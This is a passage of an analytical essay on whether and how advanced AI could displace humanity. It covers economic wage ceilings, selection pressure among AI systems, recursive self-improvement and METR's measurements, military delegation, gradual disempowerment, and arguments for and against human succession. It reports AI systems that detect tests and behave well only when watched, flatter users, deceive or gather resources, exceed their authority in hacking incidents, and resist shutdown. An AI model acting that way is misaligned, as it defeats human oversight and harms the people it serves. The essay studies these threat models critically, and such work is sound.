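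Some of these forecasters now give dates for displacement, meaning loss of control. Eli Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or a government would be overthrown. Mother Jones called the possibility of an overthrow by May an outlier and reported that even people who fear such risks mostly expect them to be a few years away.

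Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, thinks the fast forecasts extend the wrong trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argued that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. OpenAI has published data on the length of real research tasks its models complete inside the company. The length of task they could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. This seriously challenges forecasts based on task length. It is less clear how far it undermines METR's November report, which measured progress at Anthropic. Naam said Anthropic had not released comparable data.

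The economist John Quiggin was more dismissive in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026). He reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, said the book had anticipated nearly all the current claims, and compared superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always predicted to be 20 years away. That description fits many of the older forecasts, but Cotra's dates have moved closer, from 2050 to 2040. In November Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also asked for far more and better evidence.

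## How superior machines would displace people

Machines can surpass people at a task without displacing them. Chess programs have been stronger than the world champion since 1997, but people still compete for the title. The forecast's fifth claim therefore needs a mechanism by which superior ability leads to lost work, lost control or extinction. Forecasters have proposed several, most of which don't require machines to be hostile to people.

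### Market competition

Moravec's version starts with ordinary business. A company that replaces its workers with cheaper machines can undercut companies that don't, and the same pressure later applies to its managers. Each step is a decision by someone who wants to stay in business. In *Robot* he compared the outcome to what happened when the Panama isthmus rose and northern mammals drove many of their South American competitors extinct. In a completely free market, he wrote, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people were "squeezed out of existence". (The analogy is looser than he made it sound. Opossums and armadillos went the other way and still live in North America.)

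The argument has two parts, since wages have to fall and the cost of living has to stay out of reach. The wage part is simple. Suppose a job takes $R$ operations a second, and renting one operation a second for an hour costs $p$. Once a machine does the job as well as a person, no employer has a financial reason to pay a wage $w$ above the cost of the computing that replaces it:

$$w \le R\,p.$$

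An H100 processor does about $10^{15}$ operations a second, which is Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain. Renting one cost roughly $2 to $4 an hour in 2026. At $3, the ceiling on wages depends on the brain estimate as follows:

| Operations a second needed | H100s | Highest hourly wage | For a 2,000-hour year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ (Moravec, 1988) | 0.01 | $0.03 | $60 |
| $10^{15}$ (Carlsmith's middle estimate) | 1 | $3 | $6,000 |
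| $10^{16}$ (de Garis, Kurzweil) | 10 | $30 | $60,000 |
| $10^{17}$ (top of Carlsmith's main range) | 100 | $300 | $600,000 |

The middle estimate puts the wage ceiling at less than half the American federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, while de Garis's puts it at about what a full-time American worker typically earns. Each tenfold error in the brain estimate moved Moravec's dates by only a few years, but it raises or lowers the wage ceiling by a factor of ten.

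The true cost could be higher. Programs rarely use all of a chip's rated speed, and holding a brain's worth of memory would take about 1,600 H100s, or $4,800 an hour, though many copies running on the same chips could share that cost. Manual work also requires a body, but that might not add much. A $20,000 household robot that could do the work would cost $2 an hour if it worked 2,000 hours a year for five years. The ceiling also falls as computing gets cheaper. If prices halve every two and a half years, $3 an hour becomes 19 cents in ten years.

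Economists have an old reason to doubt that cheap machines would leave people with nothing to do. In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can solve 100 engineering problems or cook 20 meals, while a person can solve one problem or cook two meals. In the time it takes to cook one meal, the machine could solve five problems, but the person could solve only half of one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking, despite being slower at it. If there are more problems than the machines have time for, their owner does better by paying people to cook and keeping the machines on engineering.

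But the person's two meals are a tenth of what the machine could cook in the same hour. If the machine rents for $3 an hour, its owner will pay at most 30 cents for them. So comparative advantage makes trade worthwhile, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can live on the earnings. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, because most of them could no longer earn enough by hauling to cover their keep.

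The outcome therefore depends on how scarce computing is. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the common comparison of people with ants, which a superior intelligence might still find worth trading with because its own time has other uses. They suggest that an economic model by Pascual Restrepo, of Yale, can be read as a formal version of this idea. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumed that computing can do all economically valuable work. In Restrepo's slides, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

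$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha},$$

where $L$ is human labor, $Q$ is the computing assigned to that work, and $\alpha$ is the computing needed to replace one unit of labor. The supply of both people and computing is limited.

Restrepo separated "bottleneck" work, which growth depends on, from "supplementary" work, which it can do without. As computing expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. A worker's wage approaches the value of what the computing needed to replace that worker could produce elsewhere. This is the same ceiling as before, except that the price of computing now reflects its scarcity. Labor's share of national income approaches zero.

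*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about $10^{22}$ operations a second. If replacing one worker takes about $10^{15}$ operations a second, that capacity could replace ten million people out of a global workforce of about 3.7 billion. Computing would be scarce at first, and wages could stay well above what the hardware costs to make. If capacity doubled every year, it would match the whole workforce in eight or nine years. Ten years after that, people would supply about a thousandth of the world's capacity to work and earn about a thousandth of its income. Their wages might not have fallen, because total income would have grown enormously.

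Restrepo expects many people to keep their jobs. Fortune (2026) quotes his suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated", because economic growth doesn't depend on it and computing power is more useful elsewhere.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* changes the model's assumption that physical and mental tasks take about the same amount of computing to automate. If physical bottleneck work takes far more, people could keep doing it, and keep a share of income, for a long time. They could do so forever only if computing stops growing or if no amount of it can do the work. This protection looks temporary, because robots seem to lag mainly for lack of training data, which developers may find ways to collect.

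Moravec's fear about the cost of living holds only if there is something people need that machines can't produce more of. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models wages as depending on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation. Automation takes tasks away from people, while accumulating capital (machines, buildings and so on) makes the remaining labor scarcer and more valuable. If enough tasks remain hard to automate, wages rise forever. If a fixed resource such as minerals holds the economy back, growth can stall and wages collapse. Land is another fixed resource. There are now about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that much land in a sunny place might average 20 kilowatts, enough to run and cool perhaps 15 H100 chips. If each chip could earn more than a person, the chips' owner could outbid the person for the land.

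Moravec recognized the objection that nobody lives in a completely free market. Governments collect taxes, and he thought they could use the revenue to support people in comfort on the output of robots, perhaps for a long time. People who own shares in the machines wouldn't need wages. Competition could therefore end most people's economic role while leaving them rich, provided they keep enough political power to enforce taxes and property rights.

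### Natural selection

De Garis thought that artilects with bred circuits would be too complex to predict. But unpredictability is no particular reason to expect machines to become hostile or ambitious, unless some process favours the ambitious ones.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection applies to AI systems. Such selection happens whenever individuals differ, pass their traits on, and leave more or fewer copies because of those traits, so it doesn't require genes. AI systems meet these conditions because companies build many different systems, reuse the code and data of the successful ones, and run more copies of those that make money. Hendrycks expected competition to favour systems that do more human work with less supervision, including some that deceive people or gather resources when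 doing so gets results.

A small advantage is enough for one type of AI system to outnumber the others, if the advantage lasts. Suppose that 1 per cent of AI systems are a pushier type, and that in each generation developers make 10 per cent more copies of each pushy system than of each other system. The pushy systems become a majority after 49 generations, or about 12 years if a new generation arrives every three months.

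Hendrycks also doubted that machines would evolve kindness towards people. Animals help their relatives, and they help partners who can repay them. Machines are not related to people, and people will have less to offer as machines improve.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that the same conditions hold for farm animals and pets. Selection turned wolves into dogs because people chose which animals would breed. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, and by the sixth generation some pups whimpered for human attention and licked their keepers. Boudry and Friederich argued that if people decide which AI systems to copy, they can select for obedience in the same way, even in a ruthless market, because customers don't want disobedient products. But they agreed with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very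 dangerous if they went feral, reproducing without human supervision.

Companies still decide which models to copy, so the comparison with domestication is reasonable for now. But breeders have to be able to see the trait they are selecting for, and an AI system, unlike a fox, might behave well only when it recognises a test. According to METR's list of research notes, *Notas de investigación*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a system behaves as people intend) and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Breeders can also select for the wrong trait. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings.

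Developers also haven't made AI reliably obedient, since AI agents exceeded their authority in several of the 2026 hacking incidents mentioned in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Boudry and Friederich are right that selection doesn't automatically produce selfish machines, but their reply depends on breeders being able to tell a tame machine from one that only acts tame.

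### Machines that improve machines

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion needs a premise that his definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't provide. Even if such a machine can design a better one, the next improvement may be smaller or take longer. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. If that is true at every step, even slightly better machines eventually lead to vastly better ones.

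AI researcher Toby Walsh thought machines might well surpass people, but in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) he gave six reasons why runaway growth in machine intelligence need not follow. Yampolskiy answered each one in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). Some of the reasons matter little to displacement. For example, Walsh noted that no machine can solve undecidable problems, but a machine could displace people without solving any.

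Walsh's best point was that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligent machine would by definition be better than people at AI research too. He admitted that nobody knows how much improvement is possible, and thought this was probably Walsh's strongest objection.

Walsh also argued that easy improvements come first, so a machine could improve itself an infinite number of times and still never pass a certain level. For example,

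$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 2.$$

Yampolskiy pointed out that shrinking steps can also add up without limit, as in

$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \dots = \infty.$$

This is true, but the sum takes 12,367 terms to reach 10 and about 272 million to reach 20. Growth without a limit can be extremely slow, so the reply shows only that Walsh's ceiling isn't inevitable. An explosion also requires each improvement to arrive sooner than the last.

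The philosopher David Thorstad developed the case for diminishing returns in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He drew on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping Moore's law going in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argued that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole.

A simple model shows how much diminishing returns matter. Suppose that each doubling of the machines' ability doubles the research they can do, but that each new doubling takes $d$ times as much research as the one before. If one doubling takes a time $T_n$, the next takes

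$$T_{n+1} = \frac{d}{2}\,T_n.$$

Progress slows when $d$ is greater than 2, but when $d$ is less than 2, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many fit into a finite time, $T_1/(1 - d/2)$. Bloom's figures cover about 21 doublings of transistor density, so an 18-fold rise in researchers implies that $d$ was about 1.15. With that value of $d$ and a first doubling that took two years, the machines' ability would become infinite in less than five years.

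That can't happen, and in reality not everything speeds up along with the researchers, as it does in the model. But Bloom's evidence isn't enough to rule out a runaway, because ideas for better chips evidently became harder to find much more slowly than self-improving researchers would multiply. Thorstad's point about the slowest part of research is more persuasive. If a tenth of the work is experiments and construction that nobody can hurry, even instant thinking would make research only ten times as fast.

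Until recently people argued about this without measurements from inside a leading AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supplied some, though in heavily redacted form. METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, based partly on an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change.

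*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025.

The index also covers mostly well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR warned it could be overstating the acceleration if messier work has not sped up as much. In a METR study published in March 2026, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

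In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. Such impressions can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, overall progress could still have only doubled. If AI makes 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't help with the rest, the whole job goes about twice as fast.

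Other data show that the help is uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. This is what one would expect from Thorstad's argument, though agents were also improving quickly on the slow parts.

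METR looked for a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months and found none, but its view changed several times as more data arrived. It also understood that AI couldn't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw signs that this might soon change. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

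The result surprised some close observers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Better measurements may be hard to get, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. On 30 November METR described a pilot study that avoids relying on people's impressions. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two AI models and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster.

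A single doubling of pace is consistent with both the early stage of an intelligence explosion and a very good new tool that gives a one-time boost. Only further measurements can distinguish them. Although an explosion would not displace anyone by itself, it would matter because governments, workers and safety testers would have much less time to respond, and one company or country might get far ahead of the rest.

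### Military rivalry

In *March of the Machines*, Kevin Warwick relied more on arms races than on a sudden runaway. He argued that armies would keep giving their weapons more autonomy, because a machine that waits for a person's approval loses to one that doesn't. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can already detect and fire at an incoming missile without an operator's decision, since a sailor might not react in time. Warwick thought machines that modify themselves might also acquire a "will to survive", at first by accident, and then resist attempts to switch them off. He considered a takeover all but inevitable and expected humanity to become "merely an insignificant historical dot".

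The rivalry argument works even if every government would rather keep people in charge. Let $q$ be the chance that a rival hands its weapons over to machines, $L$ the loss from facing such weapons without having any, and $R$ the expected cost of losing control of one's own. A government that cares only about these risks will delegate when

$$qL > R.$$

If both sides reason this way, each one's preparations raise the other's estimate of $q$. A treaty could lower it, but an inspector can't easily tell from the outside whether a drone has a human operator.

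However, $R$ may be very large, because armies value obedience at least as much as speed and don't want weapons that might choose their own enemies. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, who discussed Warwick's book in the journal *Human Physiology* in 2000, wrote that people could use other machines to fight any that rebelled. That would help only if the loyal machines were about as capable and didn't share the fault that made the others rebel, which is uncertain if both come from the same few developers.

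Governments will probably be most willing to delegate fast, narrow tasks, such as missile defence, to machines. They would lose control of a whole army only if they delegated much broader decisions. Warwick gives a reason they might do so, but does not show that they would ignore the danger.

### De Garis's artilect war

De Garis expected people to start killing before any machine did. In his scenario, household robots get smarter every year until the public begins to panic. Political parties form around the question of whether to build artilects, and then people assassinate company heads and burn down robot factories. The Terrans, who oppose artilects, know they would have no chance once the machines exist. They therefore plan to act first, by seizing the world government that de Garis expected by mid-century and killing both the Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and the Cyborgs, who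 want to become them. The Cosmists foresee this and arm themselves.

Fear of a first strike is a recognised cause of war, so this part of the scenario makes sense if the two camps exist. De Garis's evidence for them was a vote he took at his lectures. Audiences usually split between 60–40 and 40–60 on whether to build artilects despite the risk of extinction. But he also noticed that most people were, like him, "highly ambivalent", which makes the votes weak evidence that people would be ready to kill for either side.

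He predicted billions of deaths by extending a graph of three earlier conflicts to the late twenty-first century. He put the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million deaths, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million. If deaths kept growing at the average exponential rate between the first and last of these wars, a war around 2090 would kill between 4 billion and 17 billion people. The upper figure is well above the 10.3 billion at which the United Nations expects the world's population to peak.

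Three wars can't establish a trend, especially three picked from a much longer list. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed 20 million people or more between 1850 and 1864, as many as de Garis gives for the First World War half a century later. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. Billions of deaths are still possible, whatever the trend, because of nuclear weapons and the damage they could do to the food supply. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion people.

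The artilect war is also an odd way for machines to displace people. If the Terrans won, no artilects would exist to displace anyone, and if the war destroyed the chip factories, neither side would get what it wanted for a long time. Machines would take over only if the Cosmists won or if both sides had relied on machines to fight for them.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without war or rebellion, even if no AI system ever planned to take power. It argues that institutions serve people reasonably well partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need soldiers, officials and taxpayers. A government that treats its people badly enough risks strikes, desertion and lost tax revenue.

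Governments and culture depend on people, and AI could gradually remove this dependence. In rich countries, about half of government revenue comes from personal income tax and social security contributions. If machines did most of the work, that money would have to come from companies and the owners of capital, and governments would have more reason to listen to them. Machines might also carry out an order to fire on a crowd that police and soldiers could refuse. Culture could shift too, as AI systems write more of what people read and become their companions and advisers.

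Each change makes the others harder to resist. For example, companies with more money can lobby for weaker rules on automation, and an automated media industry can persuade voters that the rules are unnecessary. People might object at every stage but have less power each year to stop the changes. Kulveit and colleagues thought that this loss of power could become permanent, and that it might end in extinction if institutions stopped providing what people need to live.

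Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test, because their governments also get money without needing much of their people's labor. Many are autocracies that neglect their citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. Retired people also do little paid work, yet they have great influence in most democracies because they vote. Both cases suggest that strong institutions can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. The comparison is imperfect, because human officials still run Norway, and most workers have a reason to defend pensions because they expect to retire.

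Critics also ask why people would let this happen if their AI systems were obedient. Shareholders could tell the machines running their companies to respect human interests, and voters could tell AI advisers to warn them if they were losing influence. If the systems ignored these instructions, the problem would be disobedience, which is an older worry.

Kulveit answered in a follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), that many such replies move the difficulty elsewhere. A technical researcher, for instance, assumes that governments will handle it, while someone who studies governments assumes that obedient AI will. Even an obedient AI adviser that tells a shareholder the truth may not solve the problem. If her company keeps people in charge and its competitors don't, it may lose its customers, and she may decide to automate after all.

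That extends Moravec's competitive pressure to governments. He counted on taxes to protect people from the market, but a government under the same pressure may not be willing to collect them. The critics have a good point about timing, because people would still hold most of the power when the process began and could write protections into law before they needed them. Whether they would do so depends partly on whether they saw the change as a loss.

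## Whether displacement should be welcomed or prevented

Some authors think humanity should welcome its displacement, and a few think it has a duty to bring it about. They welcome different kinds of displacement. A person might be glad to let machines do all the work, and willing to let them govern, but still object to a future without people.

### Machines as children

Moravec argued for accepting displacement by comparing it to parenthood. Parents know that their children will probably outlive them, and many hope to be surpassed. In *Mind Children* he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, because people would build them and they would carry human culture forward. He expected people to live on the machines' labor for a time and then, like "aged parents, silently fade away". He thought little would be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about their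 makers.

Moravec's claim about descent is more literally true now than it was in 1988, because language models learn from human writing. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, also loosely compared the development of robots to human evolution, from factory machines as flexible as single-celled organisms to future robots that would learn like mammals. But a machine can learn from people without caring about what they care about, just as a spy may know a country's history and literature better than most of its citizens do without sharing their loyalty to it.

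Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, rejected the family comparison. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) thought a robot's existence would be so unlike a human one that "the robots would in no sense be our children".

Even if the machines are humanity's descendants, that is no argument for extinction by force. Parents can accept that their children will outlive them because the parents would die anyway, and not at their children's hands. A takeover that killed everyone would cut short billions of lives, including those of human children. The analogy better fits a slow decline in which each generation has fewer children, lives comfortably on what the machines produce and dies of old age. Moravec described roughly this in 1988, but in his later book robot industries price people out of food and land, which is less like children succeeding their parents.

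Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's artificial-intelligence laboratory, borrowed Moravec's phrase for a different argument. Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, thought people should want to become machines, because biology limits how long they live and how much they can learn. Average life spans had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but the maximum had stayed near 115. Thomas Landauer (a psychologist, not the physicist of the erasure limit) had reviewed memory experiments and found that people couldn't learn and retain more than about two bits a second for long. Twelve hours a day at that rate for 100 years comes to

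$$2 \times 43{,}200 \times 36{,}500 \approx 3 \times 10^9$$

bits, which would fit on a compact disc. Minsky expected people to replace their failing organs, and eventually every part of their brains, with better artificial ones. He saw little point in talking about "us" and "them". Robots would inherit the Earth, he concluded, "but they will be our children", and humanity's job was to ensure that the long struggle of evolution did not end in "meaningless waste".

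Minsky's answer covers both a future in which people rebuild themselves and somebody remains who remembers being human, and a very different one in which engineers build new minds from scratch and human minds die out. Dropping the words "us" and "them" doesn't settle which of these will happen, or what becomes of people who want to stay as they are. His appeal to evolution is also weak, because evolution had no goal that humanity could fail to reach, and the deaths of past creatures don't oblige anyone to build anything.

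### A duty to build something greater

De Garis gave his Cosmists the more ambitious argument that human concerns look "pathetic" beside what an artilect could explore and understand, because people live about 80 years in a universe that is billions of years old and contains a trillion trillion stars. Cosmists would feel that they were building gods, and their cause would serve as a "scientist's religion". Notes for an episode of The Gray Area, a Vox podcast, similarly describe present-day enthusiasts' vision as borrowing from old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence.

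The size of the universe is not a reason to think artilects would matter more than people. An asteroid-sized artilect 6 kilometres across would be a few thousand times as wide as a person is tall. But the observable universe is more than $10^{23}$ times as wide as the artilect, so if being small makes a creature's concerns trivial, the artilect's concerns are trivial too.

Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, can make a case for welcoming displacement. Suppose a universe full of happy machines would contain 1,000 times as much well-being as the best human future. A gamble with a 1 per cent chance of that universe and a 99 per cent chance of nothing would then have ten times the expected well-being of a guaranteed best human future. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a cosmos filled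 with blissful AIs.

Even someone who accepts this arithmetic has a reason not to hurry. Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that the universe's resources will last for billions of years, so delay wastes only a tiny fraction of them. If a good future would last a billion years, reducing the chance of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Many philosophers also deny that anyone has a duty to create happy beings, because a being who never exists is not deprived of anything.

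Not every defender of succession wants to maximise something. One reader who replied to *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* agreed that a formula for value must be wrong if it gives the top score to a uniform cloud of gas. The reader compared succession to replacing some poor forests with a magnificent new one while keeping others for variety, though people, unlike trees, can object to being replaced.

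De Garis also gave the Cosmists arguments from human curiosity, commercial momentum and military rivalry. These bear on whether anyone could stop artilects, not on whether anyone should want them. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), relies on inevitability too. He gave a talk called "AI Succession" in Shanghai in 2023 and set out his reasoning again in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. It has four premises:

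1. No single authority speaks for humanity or decides how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

Sutton concludes that digital or enhanced beings will inevitably succeed humans, and he encourages people to take pride in this. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that the writer David Price calls technologists who are content with such an outcome "cheerful apocalyptics".

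Sutton's fourth premise is doubtful when applied to people, since the most intelligent rarely run countries. It is more plausible when the gap in intelligence is as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees, but chimpanzees didn't design humans and had no chance to prevent their emergence. If Sutton is right about all four premises, people may as well accept succession, but that wouldn't be a reason to hasten it.

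Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk in 2015 of "speciesism", meaning that Musk favoured people merely because of their species. In Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, the journalist Sigal Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves. This isn't quite enough, because any privileged group could say the same. A better reply is that treating others as equals doesn't require anyone to give up their place to them. A householder can accept that a stranger's life matters as much as his own and still not owe the stranger his house or his life.

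### Conditions for a successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, favours succession only by what he calls a "Worthy Successor", an entity that exceeds humanity in ability and moral value. In particular, he wants it to be conscious and to keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. According to Samuel, Faggella organised an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. When a speaker named Carson suggested that AI could remain "just a tool for us", Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed.

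His first condition addresses the worry that a successor might have no experiences. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* describes an extreme case, in which a machine built to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It isn't conscious, makes no art, and does research only to improve its paperclip technology. John Searle's doubts about machine understanding made no difference to the forecast, but whether a successor has an inner life matters a great deal to whether displacement should be welcomed. If a machine without an inner life can run a civilisation, then once people were gone, there might be no one left for whom anything could be good or bad.

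Minsky dismissed this objection. He thought that philosophers who claimed to prove that machines can't be conscious had assumed some "magical spark that has no detectable properties". That is a fair reply to someone who claims to know that machines have no experiences, but anyone who proposes to replace humanity with machines needs evidence that machines do have experiences. Language models make such evidence harder to interpret, because they have learned from countless human descriptions of feelings and can describe feelings whether or not they have any.

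Faggella's conditions are better than welcoming whatever comes next, but a company racing its competitors has little reason to wait until a machine meets them. There is also no agreement on who would judge whether one does. A judge who let a machine replace humanity when 95 per cent sure that it was conscious would be taking a one-in-twenty chance of irreversibly ending all experience on Earth. A successor as good as the one Faggella hopes for would presumably not want to harm people, so it is unclear why people would have to disappear.

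### Survival and consent

De Garis's Terrans argue that building artilects would endanger human survival. Artilects might come to see people as pests, their behaviour would be too complex to predict, and they could easily wipe people out if they decided to. The danger would fall on everyone, including those who had opposed building them, so the Terrans regard the Cosmists as supremely selfish.

A careful argument for halting the AI race doesn't depend on disaster being likely. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, the Swedish statistician Häggström argues that people who oppose a halt must be very confident that the race will turn out safely for some other reason. He thinks they may be right, but he isn't willing to bet humanity's future on it, and he asks them to state how confident they are.

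The best objection to delaying AI is that people alive today can't wait millions of years. About 62 million die each year, and more capable AI might find treatments that would save some of them. If it could prevent every death from its first day, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point to save more lives than it lost in a world of 8 billion people. Real medical progress would be far slower, which lowers that threshold, and the calculation leaves out future generations. Both points favor delay, provided that safety researchers use the time well.

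De Garis's Terrans would go much further than delay and kill a few million Cosmists rather than risk billions of lives. If only the number of deaths mattered, killing 5 million people to save 8 billion would be justified by any chance of extinction greater than 1 in 1,600. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely, so this reasoning would permit mass murder on little more than a suspicion. The killing would also fail to prevent the deaths it was meant to prevent, because de Garis forecasts that the resulting artilect war would kill billions anyway. Laws and treaties are a less violent way to act on the same fear.

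The objection about consent would hold even if the danger were small. Qureshi summarises a podcast interview which raised the concern that few people have the skills to build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs could shape decisions that affect all of civilisation. Defenders of AI can answer that nobody held a world vote on electricity or antibiotics, and that requiring everyone's agreement would have stopped both. But societies could correct most of the mistakes they made with those technologies, and consent matters more when a decision is permanent and nobody can opt out. Elected governments could give consent on their citizens' behalf, though imperfectly, by voting on whether to allow machines that could displace humanity.

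De Garis tried to measure opinion by holding votes at his lectures. The results were usually within ten points of an even split. He asked, "Do you feel personally that humanity should build artilects", and in the question he described artilects as godlike and warned that they might decide to wipe out humanity.

These votes show little about what humanity wants. People who choose to attend a lecture on artilects are unusual, and they voted just after hearing de Garis give one. His wording was loaded in both directions, since "godlike" makes the project sound glorious and "wipe out humanity" makes it sound insane. He also gave no odds, so two people with the same values could vote differently because one imagined a 1 per cent risk and the other 50 per cent. Differences between talks also mean little, because chance alone can shift the result by about ten points either way in a random sample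 of 100 people.

The answers to Minsky's informal polls varied with whom he asked. At least three-quarters of his audiences seemed to think that human life spans were already too long, while his scientist friends said they could happily use several centuries. On de Garis's subject, the Future of Life Institute surveyed a better sample, 2,000 American adults, in 2025. Of these, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for such limits, so its wording also deserves scrutiny.

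### Giving up some research

Joy met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998, read part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before publication, and began to fear that his own work on computers might help build humanity's replacement. He worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) as well as robots. All of these could produce things that copy themselves, so a single accident might spread without limit. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but he thought a small group might misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone.

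He thought escaping into space would leave most people behind and might take the problem along, and that a defensive shield against self-copying machines could be as dangerous as the machines themselves. That left "relinquishment", by which he meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The example is less encouraging than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors who could have discovered it. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be even harder for technologies that companies develop for profit. He asked for more openness,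 and for scientists to adopt a code of ethics and have the courage to report violations.

*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply to Bill Joy published at Extropy.org, called his thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic. Kurzweil objected that a broad ban would push research underground, where responsible people would have less influence over it, and would deny patients new treatments. He accepted narrower limits, such as a ban on self-copying machines that can survive in the wild.

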